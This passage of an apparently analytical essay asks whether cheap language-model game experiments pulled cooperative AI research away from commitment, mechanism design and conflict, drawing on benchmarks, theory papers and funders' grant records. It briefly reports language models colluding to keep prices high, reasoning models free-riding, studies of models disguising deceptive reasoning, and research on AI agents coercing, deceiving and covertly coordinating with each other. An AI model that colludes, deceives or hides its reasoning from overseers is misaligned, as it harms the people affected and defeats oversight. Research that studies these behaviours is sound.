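CoopEval covers only part of mechanism design. Tewolde and colleagues point out that they modify existing games, whereas economists in mechanism design usually construct a game from scratch. Every prompt also states everyone's payoffs, so the players have no private information to reveal. The mechanism design problem in the 2020 agendas was largely how to get people or machines to reveal what they privately know and want.

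Researchers could add private information cheaply by telling each model a different value for an item and having the models bid for it. They could then compare an auction in which winners pay their own bid with one in which they pay the second-highest bid. Success would show that models understand known rules. It is harder to invent good rules for a new situation, or to prove that nobody can manipulate them, and such a proof requires theory as well as games.

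Language models may also help design mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 framework by Liu, Guo and Conitzer that uses language models for automated mechanism design and aims to make the results interpretable. This aim is relevant to Dafoe and colleagues' worry about rules that no voter can understand.

The Concordia contest moved further from the standard games by placing language-model agents in social dilemmas that they had to resolve through conversation. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) studied how well such agents generalise. These scenarios resemble the bargaining in the 2020 agendas more than a payoff table does, but conversation alone does not give agents a way to make binding promises.

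The people involved are also relevant to the drift claim. Smith's co-authors include Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, and several organisers of the Melting Pot contest. Smith and colleagues also credit Tewolde among the participants who made notable contributions. He later studied contracts and mediators, so he worked with language-model agents before he worked on commitment. One career cannot establish a pattern, but it shows that such experiments can lead researchers towards the harder problems as well as away from them.

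### Stakes written in a prompt

Describing a nuclear crisis in a prompt takes no more work than describing a prisoner's dilemma. A text simulation of this kind can show whether a model recommends threats, gives in to them or escalates after a refusal, and how far its advice depends on the wording. Lorè and Heydari's summit between heads of state was a very simple version. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues, again including Clifton, used a variant of the board game Diplomacy to test cooperation between language models. Coercion has also become a research topic, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has announced a seminar for November 2026 on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

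Such experiments cannot reproduce the stakes of a real conflict. In *Homo-Silicus*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) tested how models respond to larger stakes by repeating a study by Yamagishi and colleagues. In the original study, 162 Japanese students played prisoner's dilemmas worth 100, 200 or 400 yen and cooperated less as the stakes rose. Polachek and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to simulate 400 students each, facing the same choices.

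None of the models matched the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, and GPT-4 cooperated at about the same low rate throughout. The order of the games mattered more than the amounts, with all three models cooperating most in the first game they saw and least in the last, whatever the stakes. Their cooperation therefore fell as the stakes rose when the smallest stake came first, as the students' had, but increased with the stakes when the largest came first. A researcher who had only run the games from smallest stake to largest could have concluded that the models treated stakes much as people do.

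These models are now old, and newer ones may handle the order of games better. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that cooperation in more recent models also changes with the size of the payoffs. But the students received real money, while a model can respond to a larger number without having more to lose, because changing 100 to 400 in its prompt changes only the text.

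Experiments with people have a milder version of this problem, since a payment of 400 yen is less than $3. Economists have looked for larger stakes in television game shows that resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Polachek and colleagues report that one study of such a show found no important effect of stakes, while two studies of another found less cooperation when more money was involved. Even the largest television prize is a poor guide to how people would act in a war, but a human winner, unlike a language model, can spend the money.

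The lack of real stakes matters most for threats. In Clifton's example, carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2. In a simulation, that loss is a sentence in the prompt. A model may carry out the threat because it weighed the loss, because it was following the story, or because nothing it does has any consequences. The transcript may look the same in all three cases, so a high rate of carried-out threats would not show that a real government's threats were credible.

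Yet a model advising a government in a real crisis would also learn about the stakes from text, and would have no more to lose personally than it does in a simulation. Written stakes are therefore less of a problem for predicting what the model will recommend than they would be in an experiment with people. The simulation would need to resemble what an adviser receives, with long and contradictory reports instead of a payoff table, and the model would have to be unable to recognise it as a test. Researchers could then learn whether the model tends to recommend escalation, but not whether the government would follow its advice or whether the other side would believe the threat.

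## What the published record shows about a shift

Nobody appears to have counted cooperative AI papers by topic since 2020, so any change in the share of work on commitment, mechanism design and conflict is unmeasured. The nearest counts cover broader fields and don't show whether cooperative AI has moved toward simple games. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that the number of AI safety papers has grown since 2016 and that safe reinforcement learning is a prominent topic. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) groups more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reports growth in safety research and in studies of agents.

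The evidence is better on a stronger version of the claim, that work on the harder problems stopped or nearly stopped. It comes from surveys, the later history of particular lines of research, and the careers of individual researchers.

### What surveys include

*Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), begins its review of experiments with simple two-player matrix games, citing Akata and colleagues and Lorè and Heydari among others. One benchmark it describes tests models on 144 two-by-two games. The survey also covers auctions, bargaining, and the party games Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players hide their roles. In one study of price-setting, language models colluded to keep prices above competitive levels.

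Sun and colleagues' review mentions no experiment with contracts or other binding commitments in its account of language models as players. The two early contract experiments that Tewolde and colleagues cite, by Yocum and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, had already appeared at workshops, so a count based on the review would have missed them.

The survey covers mechanism design under a different heading, the training of language models, so a count limited to game experiments would miss this work. Developers train models on the judgements of many people, who often disagree, so they need a way to combine conflicting preferences. Sun and colleagues cite researchers who apply social choice theory (the study of voting and similar procedures) to this problem. Some have shown that common training methods violate the theory's basic conditions, and others have proposed methods that give people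 no reason to misreport what they want. Dafoe and colleagues raised much the same questions in 2020.

In its appendix on earlier research, CoopEval, the benchmark of contracts and mediators, cites seven reinforcement learning studies of mediation, contracts or side payments, dated from 2020 to 2024, and only the two workshop papers for language models. These counts fit the idea that experimenters studied commitment more before language models became cheap, but they are weak evidence of a trend, because older methods have had more time to accumulate studies and Tewolde and colleagues chose the papers for their relevance to CoopEval. They also looked through the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two that concerned multi-agent systems, so game experiments of any kind have evidently had little influence on how people usually compare models.

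### How to count the papers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field produced 40 papers before 2023, 10 of them on commitment, and 400 afterwards, 30 of them on commitment. The number of commitment papers would have tripled, while their share of the field fell from 25 to 7.5 per cent.

The share of papers on commitment also depends on whether they are sorted by method or by problem. If another 40 of the 400 papers had language models sign contracts, sorting by method would put them under language-model games and leave the commitment share at 7.5 per cent, while sorting by problem would raise it to 70 papers, or 17.5 per cent. Because the drift claim is about problems, a sound count would record problem and method separately and let a paper belong to more than one category.

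Including work from outside the field can change the result even more. Dafoe and colleagues point out that researchers in multi-agent systems have studied institutions, norms and joint decisions for decades. Other theorists write about commitment without calling it cooperative AI. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), for example, analyses players who can commit to demands. If the invented count included 100 outside papers on commitment in each period, the share would fall from 79 to 26 per cent, even though no researcher had done anything differently. Outside work helps in judging whether a problem is neglected, but it doesn't show what cooperative AI researchers chose to do, so a sound count would report it separately.

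Whoever does the count would also have to choose the conferences, workshops and preprint collections in advance and use the same ones for both periods. Leaving out workshops would miss the first language-model experiments on contracts. The person counting should date papers by when they first appeared online. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), a study of contracts between learning agents, came out as a preprint in 2022 and in conference proceedings in 2023, so dating it by the proceedings could put it in the wrong period.

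Keywords alone would not be enough to sort the papers. *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (2019) covers 2,420 articles on the prisoner's dilemma from 1951 to 2018 and reports a manual check for papers that mention the game without analysing it. A keyword search could also miss relevant papers, since work on commitment may discuss contracts, mediators, side payments or program games without using the word "commitment". Two people should therefore classify each paper independently after reading it, then report how often they disagreed.

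### Commitment studied by other methods

Theorists kept working on commitment after 2020. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) proposed an agenda for the game theory of advanced AI that builds on the three agendas from 2020. One of their examples shows why aligning each agent separately isn't enough. Two agents each choose the quality of their half of a service, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. This is a version of the traveller's dilemma, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0, even though each agent cares mostly about quality.

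They also describe a program, published by Oesterheld in 2019, that avoids the weakness of cooperating only with exact copies of itself. It has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move. If Anna submits this program in the prisoner's dilemma, Ben gets 2 by cooperating and only 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 by defecting. Ben's program can therefore be quite different from Anna's, as long as it cooperates. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain stops after about 100 levels on average.

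Conitzer and Oesterheld wrote that their agenda as a whole "has received little study so far". Language-model game experiments were only beginning at the time, so they cannot explain the neglect, though they could have prolonged it.

*Get It in Writing* studied commitment using multi-agent reinforcement learning. As in CoopEval, a contract sets payments for particular actions and needs everyone's consent, but here only one agent proposes it. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. This result is stronger than CoopEval's theorem, under which the uncooperative equilibrium still exists.

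The stronger result comes from the proposer's position. A proposer can offer the others exactly what they would get without a contract and keep the rest, so it gains most by maximizing the total payoff. Anna and Ben together get 2 if both defect and 4 if both cooperate. Anna can propose that Ben pay her 1 on signing and that anyone who defects alone pay the other 1.5. Both then cooperate, and Anna ends up with 3 and Ben with 1, which is what he would have had without the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair in some settings.

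They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents. They report that in complex worlds such as Clean Up, the river-cleaning game later used in the Melting Pot contest, their training method came close to or beat a single controller directing all the agents. They also used a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, so researchers were relying on familiar games even when each experiment took a million training steps. Their agents cannot break a contract, because signing it changes the rewards. Researchers using a more expensive method were therefore assuming perfect enforcement before CoopEval did.

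This work has continued with and without language models. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) trained agents that can commit to their proposed plans, and report faster learning and higher rewards than with other methods. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which players promise each other payments that depend on the outcome, and something like a mediator enforces the promises. Christoffersen and Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the 2023 workshop paper on contracts between language models. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares formal contracts with agreements that language models make in ordinary conversation, to see whether vague terms make the agreements harder to enforce, which comes closer to addressing the enforcement problem than CoopEval did.

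### Agreements that need no forecast

Players can easily agree on a contract in the prisoner's dilemma because both know that they would otherwise defect. Agreement is harder in Chicken because if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither has a reason to accept a compromise. Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022, are agreements that leave no party worse off than under its default play, whatever that play would have been.

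*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Anna and Ben can each dare or swerve, and Ben can also concede, which gives Anna 8 and him 0. He would never concede by default, because swerving is always better for him. The players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and let the two notes determine what they actually do.

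| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Anna dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Anna swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Anna writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", Ben concedes and Anna pays him 3 of her 8 points. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2. They can't simply rule out the crash, because daring would then be less risky and both might do it more often. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choice between daring and swerving is the same as before. If the players choose as they would have in the original game, the agreement can't leave either of them worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have won.

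A second scheme replaces the crash with a payment. In ordinary Chicken, with the same four original outcomes, the players could agree that both will always swerve in practice. But if both write "dare", they must pay an outsider 24 points between them, which leaves each with −9, the same as if they had crashed. An outsider who thinks each player will write "dare" one time in six expects to receive 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds of a point, and should be willing to pay the players up to that much in advance. The players keep this advance payment whatever they write.

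In a real conflict, such a scheme could replace destruction with a transfer of money. The players would have to be able to afford the payment, and someone would have to be able to make them pay, so the enforcement problem would remain. The scheme also assumes that people will play two games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested other versions of their method on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common and larger, but it tended to make agreeing on which one to adopt harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

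Researchers have kept working on this idea up to 2026. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé designed programs that renegotiate when their default choices would lead to an inefficient outcome. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studied commitments that others can verify afterwards. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is computationally hard in general but can be done efficiently under some natural assumptions. Much of this research comes from a few people, so it could be set back considerably if even one of them moved to another topic.

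### Recent work on threats

Work on threats has also continued, but it is more scattered. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites a 2023 result by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation lets them cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can leave them worse off by making new threats possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about commitment in general. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment.

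*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses a defender who can use costly signals to deter an attack. In one version of the model, a defender who can commit in advance to a rule for sending signals does better than one who cannot. Without commitment, a defender of the weaker type would gain by breaking the rule, so the signals would lose their intended meaning. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni) aims to provide a general model of disputes between AI systems that can make commitments unavailable to people.

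Researchers have now used language-model experiments to study surrogate goals, which Clifton's agenda discussed as a way of deflecting threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to give in to severe, credible threats and ignore silly ones, such as a protester's threat to stop watering their own houseplants. These cheap experiments let researchers try out an idea about high-stakes conflict that had been mostly theoretical.

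### Researchers who took up language models

If cheap experiments drew people away from the harder problems, we would expect some researchers to have stopped publishing on those problems after they began using language models. Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda, kept working on theory after he added language models to his methods. He co-wrote *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* in 2023 and worked on safe Pareto improvements in program games in 2024. He also worked on the reinforcement learning agents of the Melting Pot contest and the language-model agents of the Concordia contest.

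He was also interested in measurement before the cheap experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a 2022 seminar in which he and Sammy Martin discussed how to measure progress in cooperative AI. So he may have turned to language models because they suited a question he already had, though their low cost could still have affected when he turned to them.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers behind CoopEval also came to it from theory. Tewolde had published theory since 2023, mostly on decision-makers with imperfect memory. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss such decision-makers because an AI agent may be unable to tell whether it has faced the same choice before, or whether it is a simulated copy. Conitzer, whose laboratory received a Cooperative AI Foundation grant in 2021, published his theoretical paper with Oesterheld in late 2025, months before CoopEval. David Guzman Piedrahita, another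 CoopEval author, started with experiments. He led the 2025 study that found free-riding by reasoning models in a public goods game, then moved on to contracts and mediators.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has broadened its work in a way the drift claim doesn't predict. Its list of selected publications now has a section on "model personas" beside the one on cooperation and conflict. The personas section includes studies of how training on narrow tasks can make a language model misbehave more widely, and of how models disguise deceptive reasoning. If the Center moved any effort away from conflict, some of it went to the behaviour of individual language models, which a count of prisoner's dilemma papers would not show.

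These cases show that researchers can take up language models and continue to work on commitment and conflict, but not how common this is. The cases include only researchers who were still publishing in the field, and someone who abandoned a project on bargaining would be much harder to find. A list of papers also doesn't show how a researcher divided their time, or what they would have written if language-model experiments had been expensive.

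A fairer test would be to list everyone who published on commitment, mechanism design or conflict between 2020 and 2022, and follow what each did next. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2023) uses OpenAlex, a large database of papers, to study changes of topic, but only for topics with at least 3,000 papers in each period it compares. Cooperative AI is probably too small for that method, so somebody would have to trace the researchers by hand and ask those who had changed topic why.

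## What funders asked for and what they refused

Grant records and calls for proposals show what funders were willing to pay for, and sometimes why, but they contain little about the cheapest studies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) sets a minimum of £10,000, or about $12,500, enough to run Akata and colleagues' full design twelve times at the Opus 5.5 prices assumed earlier. In 2024, most applicants told the foundation that they had spent 20 to 30 hours on their application, far longer than a simple experiment takes. A student with an idea for an $84 experiment has no reason to apply, so these records cover only researchers who wanted more money.

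### Twelve grants to the end of 2024

A $15 million philanthropic commitment from Macroscopic Ventures backs the Cooperative AI Foundation. In December 2024 the Foundation listed twelve grants. The table classifies them based on the Foundation's own summaries, and "possibly" marks the doubtful cases.

| Recipients | Subject | Award | Main method | Harder problem from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, 2021–25 | Game theory for advanced agents | $500,000 | Theory | Possibly all three |
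| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, 2021–23 | Agents that allow for each other's learning | £166,370 | Reinforcement learning | None |
| Hadfield-Menell, 2023–24 | Melting Pot contest | $134,175 | Reinforcement learning | Possibly commitment |
| Khan, 2023 | Opponent shaping | £10,000 | Reinforcement learning | None |
| Halpern, 2023–25 | Defining and signalling intentions | $123,682 | Theory | Possibly commitment |
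| Barfuss, 2023–25 | Large public goods games | €172,000 | Reinforcement learning | None |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2024 | Leaders who commit to a strategy | $140,000 | Reinforcement learning | Commitment, mechanism design |
| Procaccia, 2024–25 | Combining a group's preferences | $233,264 | Theory | Possibly mechanism design |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, 2024–25 | How people judge helping and hindering | $500,000 | Experiments with people | None |
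| Jaques and Levine, 2023–25 | Negotiation and deception | $450,000 | Language models | Possibly conflict |
| Chakraborty and Wellman, 2024–26 | Measuring cooperativeness | $347,424 | Language models, reinforcement learning | None |
| Kleiman-Weiner, 2024–26 | How norms emerge | $293,574 | Language models | None |

Only Gerstgrasser and Parkes plainly work on one of the three harder problems. They study Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond as best they can. The driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel is such a leader, but Gerstgrasser and Parkes want the leader's commitment to promote cooperation among the others. The leader can also be the game's designer, which brings the project close to mechanism design.

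These cases are doubtful for different reasons. Conitzer's laboratory studies how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation, which could include any of the three problems. Halpern's project looks for ways to let agents reward or punish each other for how reliable their signals are, but a reliable signal of intent is weaker than a binding promise. The Melting Pot contest tested enforcement and commitment among other skills. Procaccia's algorithms combine many people's preferences, as Dafoe and colleagues wanted, but they infer those preferences from behaviour, so the problem of getting people to report them honestly arises only indirectly. Jaques and Levine hope that understanding language models better will help people defend against models that can deceive or coerce.

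At $1.25 to the pound and $1.05 to the euro, the twelve grants total about $3.1 million. The one clear case accounts for 4 per cent of that, and adding all the doubtful ones raises the share to 51 per cent, so the same list can support a charge of neglect or a claim of balance. The shares also depend on whether money from other sources is counted. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced Conitzer's grant, it said that the Center on Emerging Risk Research would give his laboratory another $3 million. Including that sum lowers the share of the three grants that name language models from 35 to 18 per cent.

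Neither of the two grants from 2021 mentions language models, but one of the five that began in 2023 does, as do two of the five that began in 2024. This is consistent with a shift in method, though with so few grants, one different decision would have changed the pattern considerably. It is harder to tell what work these grants could have displaced, because the Foundation had not previously made a grant specifically about threats or coercion.

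The language-model grants were also larger on average, at $364,000 compared with about $226,000 for the other nine. Jaques and Levine's award would pay for the full design of Akata and colleagues more than 400 times, so most of it presumably went on people's time. Cheaper tokens therefore save a funder very little. If low cost changed which projects got grants, it was probably because applicants could produce a pilot result with language models before asking for money.

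Simple games also appealed to researchers who used other methods. Barfuss applies reinforcement learning to large public goods games to find out when agents learn to cooperate without being designed to. Kleiman-Weiner's project is also inspired by public goods games, but he later studied program games with Sistla, so a grant's stated subject is a poor guide to everything its recipient works on.

### Later awards on coercion and spite

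A July 2025 list of grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) has five more awards, several closer to the problem of high-stakes conflict. Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor (about $65,000) to develop ways of measuring the coercive capabilities of AI systems and to model the risks they pose. Some of these capabilities are also useful for cooperation, since an agent that can make a threat credible may be able to make a promise credible in the same way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 kronor (about $38,000) for a preliminary study of the risks to international security when AI agents interact.

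Mia Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, received £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite. Her project tests whether a model that has seen many examples of spiteful behaviour in training is more likely to become spiteful during later reinforcement learning. This matters for threats because a spiteful agent may be willing to harm itself by carrying out a threat if doing so also hurts the target.

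The other two awards concern bargaining and coalitions. Finale Doshi-Velez received $213,707 to develop tools for people who negotiate in humanitarian crises. She uses reinforcement learning to work out strategies for forming coalitions, and language models only to extract information from case files. Eugene Vinitsky received $150,974 to build agents that play Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy, and adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners without letting those partners exploit them.

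The Foundation's clearest awards on conflict came after language-model game experiments had become cheap, the opposite of what one would expect if those experiments were displacing work on conflict. But the sums were small, and Hatz and the Stockholm institute together received less than a quarter of what Jaques and Levine did. The Foundation had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not yet published, so the balance may have been different by the end of the year.

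### Money left over in 2024

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), four rounds of applications in 2024 led to three grants worth about £660,000. Two more projects, worth about £170,000, were waiting for revisions. This was less than half of what the Foundation had budgeted. It had accepted no proposals without conditions or revisions.

The Foundation had at least as much money left as it had awarded, and could not find enough proposals that it wanted to support. This is good evidence that language-model studies did not deprive good proposals on commitment of this funder's money in 2024. They may still have drawn researchers away, since somebody who might have written a strong proposal on bargaining may have been busy testing language models. Reviewing applications also took so much staff time that the Foundation had less capacity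 for its other activities, and weak applications on any subject added to that load.

A large majority of the applications were out of scope, and many of the rest did not match the Cooperative AI Foundation's priorities. The Foundation blamed the mismatch on its own failure to explain what it wanted. Its guidance on tools that help people cooperate, an area where it receives many out-of-scope applications, lists text summarisation, image analysis, general data analysis and most chatbots among the uses that do not qualify. None of these is a game experiment, and since the Foundation had deliberately kept the 2024 call wide, a study of language models in a public goods game might well have been in scope. The number of rejections is therefore weak evidence about such studies.

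Meanwhile, student interest was growing. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) reports 150 applications for the first 16 places on the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship for doctoral students. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) reports 240 for the next cohort of 14. It calls this a rise of 35 per cent, but an increase from 150 to 240 is 60 per cent. The new fellows' interests include covert coordination between agents, negotiation, and ways for groups to reach consensus. One has written tests of how language models reason about decision problems, because he thinks such properties matter for avoiding catastrophic conflict and hardly anyone has measured them. None of the 14 presents the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game as a research subject. These interests reflect the Foundation's selection, and the 226 unsuccessful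 applicants may have proposed something quite different.

### A request for measurement

For 2025, the Foundation replaced its wide scope with a list of research areas and gave priority to two of them: understanding and evaluating the capabilities that matter for cooperation, and doing the same for propensities. Later that year, Tilli published a proposal to measure agents' properties one at a time, which also separates capabilities from propensities.

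These priorities are a rival explanation for the growth of language-model experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)* asks for ways to measure capabilities in the most advanced AI systems, which by 2025 were language models or agents built on them. Researchers who wanted the money had good reason to study language models even if each experiment had cost as much as training an agent from scratch.

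Funders' stated reasons also concern the technology more than the price of using it. The summary of Jaques and Levine's grant refers to the rapid progress of language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote in its strategy that AI agents would increasingly take actions in the real world, and that only a tiny fraction of research capacity had gone into interactions between AI systems. None of these documents mentions cheap experiments as a reason for funding the work. This is weaker evidence that cost didn't matter than it may seem, because funders have little reason to record such a motive, and low costs may have helped make measurement look feasible.

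Funders' priorities cannot explain how the experiments began. Akata and colleagues posted their preprint in 2023, well before the Foundation made measurement its top priority. The Foundation may have been responding to researchers' interests as much as shaping them. It more plausibly influenced work that started in 2025 or later.

For both of its high-priority areas, the Foundation said it would accept work on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) or other approaches such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, so applicants could choose their method. If the Foundation published the number of applications by method and year, outsiders could see which approach researchers preferred when the same money was available for either. The figures would not show whether applicants chose language models for their low cost or for their relevance, but someone could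 ask them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation did not mark work on incentives as high priority. Its *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* invites proposals on how self-interested agents could reward one another, for example with money, which is close to mechanism design. If researchers moved from incentives to measurement in response, the change would not count as drift, because a funder had compared the problems and decided that measurement was more urgent. That decision may have been wrong, but it is different from choosing a problem because it suits the cheapest method.

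The Cooperative AI Foundation required applicants to explain why their results should hold in complex settings with more advanced agents, and was not asking for more payoff tables. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (High Priority)* warns that an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas is easy to exploit, and that few people would deploy it. The Foundation also tries to avoid paying for work that would soon happen anyway, which counts against a simple experiment that hundreds of people could run in an afternoon.

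### The June 2026 call

In June 2026, four organisations announced a much larger fund for research on the safety of interacting agents: the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the British research funder Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) puts the total at up to $10 million, with grants of up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in the other. Projects last one or two years.

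The full call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, names all three of the 2020 agendas among the work it builds on. The funders credit earlier researchers with "important progress using stylised games and simulated social environments", citing Akata and colleagues as an example. But they say such settings have important limitations, and call the lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds the first major bottleneck. They instead want populations of frontier agents that interact for long periods with tools, memory, limited resources and realistic ways to communicate.

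They also want the builders of these testbeds to work out when people should trust the results, which is the question of external validity. They suggest training small models to stand in for frontier ones. This could make realistic experiments considerably cheaper, but somebody would have to show that the small models behave like the frontier ones.

The funders want ways for agents to make credible commitments when no third party enforces the agreement, a part of the commitment problem that CoopEval left out. They are especially interested in commitments that are conditional on each other. An agent might use cryptography, or hand a task to a smaller agent whose code the other side can check. For example, if Anna's company wants to buy data from Ben's, each could delegate the exchange to a short program that releases its half only if the other program releases its own. This is a program game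 in the sense of Tennenholtz, whom the funders cite, and it doesn't solve the old problem of proving that the code somebody inspected is the code that runs. Applicants can also work on defences against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many.

The funders' interest in mechanism design extends beyond payments. They ask for rules that promote cooperation or prevent collusion among frontier agents in complex domains, and for methods of deciding what information to reveal to which agents. They also mention circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents can act, which could slow an event like the 2010 flash crash.

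The funders give less attention to high-stakes conflict. They list conflict among the risks that motivate the call and invite work on disputes that arise when agreements break down, but they set out no separate research direction on coercion, escalation or bargaining between powerful parties. Their list of questions is not exhaustive, so a researcher could still propose work on these topics, but would have less guidance than someone working on commitment.

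### What counts as a toy system

The call excludes "toy systems", meaning work that does not engage with frontier agents under realistic conditions, such as simple auctions and iterated normal-form games (repeated games defined by a payoff table). Applicants can still use such games if they have a concrete, credible method for extending the results to populations of agents that communicate in natural language, use tools and remember past events. The funders also exclude work on making individual agents more cooperative if applicants test the agents only alone or in pairs.

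The funders' conditions rule out a kind of setting, whichever problem the researcher studies in it. Another ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two language models would clearly fail them. CoopEval is about commitment, but it would probably fail too if proposed in its original form, because its agents play short games without tools. A plain comparison of first-price and second-price auctions among language models would probably fail as well, even though it is about mechanism design.

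The exclusion matters for theory because classical work on the harder problems uses the same small games. Safe Pareto improvements are easiest to explain in Chicken, and much of the research on program games concerns a single prisoner's dilemma. The exclusion would also cover a proof about these games that doesn't show how the result carries over to realistic agents. Applied strictly, it would rule out some of the research that the drift claim describes as neglected.

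The call does allow theoretical work. Applicants may analyse protocols mathematically, and the funders ask for formal definitions of when a group of agents acts as a single agent. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes another possible source of funding for theorists, the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute created this fund of more than £27 million, which covers game theory, economics and cryptography. It supports alignment research in general, however, so a paper on bargaining may not fit. The examples of past awards in Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, another call for multi-agent research, include game environments for training agents and a method for detecting collusion.

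The exclusion is good evidence that these funders considered simple games insufficient for their purposes, but it does little to show that such games had displaced other work. The same list excludes the alignment and interpretability of single agents, which the funders plainly do not regard as worthless. They say they generally left topics out because others were pursuing them, because the topics concerned individual agents, or because they fell outside the call's technical focus. A funder might also rule out toy systems after receiving too many proposals about them, but the call gives no count of such proposals.

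The awards would show more than the call does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* promised decisions in autumn 2026. On 26 October, the foundation's blog listed no announcement of the awards, and its latest post was dated 9 September.

Once the funders name the recipients, somebody could use the list to test whether cost had limited researchers' choices. A grant of $1 million removes much of the financial reason for choosing a payoff table over a long simulation. If people who had published only simple experiments then began studying commitment in realistic settings, cost would be a plausible reason for their earlier choices. But they might have changed subject mainly because they had promised to work on the funders' topics. A better test would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed out and see whether they pursued the same questions with less money or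 went back to simple games.

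## What cheap research tools did to other sciences

Nobody can observe what cooperative AI researchers would have studied since 2023 without language models. But the cost of a research tool has fallen suddenly in other fields, and economists had a comparison group in two cases, a set of genetically engineered mice and a motion sensor made for video games. The evidence is weaker for a third case, social psychologists' move to online participants, but that case looks more like language-model game experiments.

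A cheap tool can bring in people who could not have worked in a field before, lead existing researchers to switch problems, and widen or narrow the range of questions the field studies. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a problem's share of the field can fall when newcomers choose other problems, even if nobody stops working on it.

### Engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of altering mouse genes. Onco mice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer and other diseases, and Cre-lox mice have a gene turned off in a chosen tissue. DuPont's licence limited sharing between laboratories, required yearly reports and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product. Few institutions signed it, and a laboratory needed at least 18 months to build its own mouse. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health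 negotiated agreements that let academics use both kinds of mice without royalties. Access to knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene, did not change because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on them.

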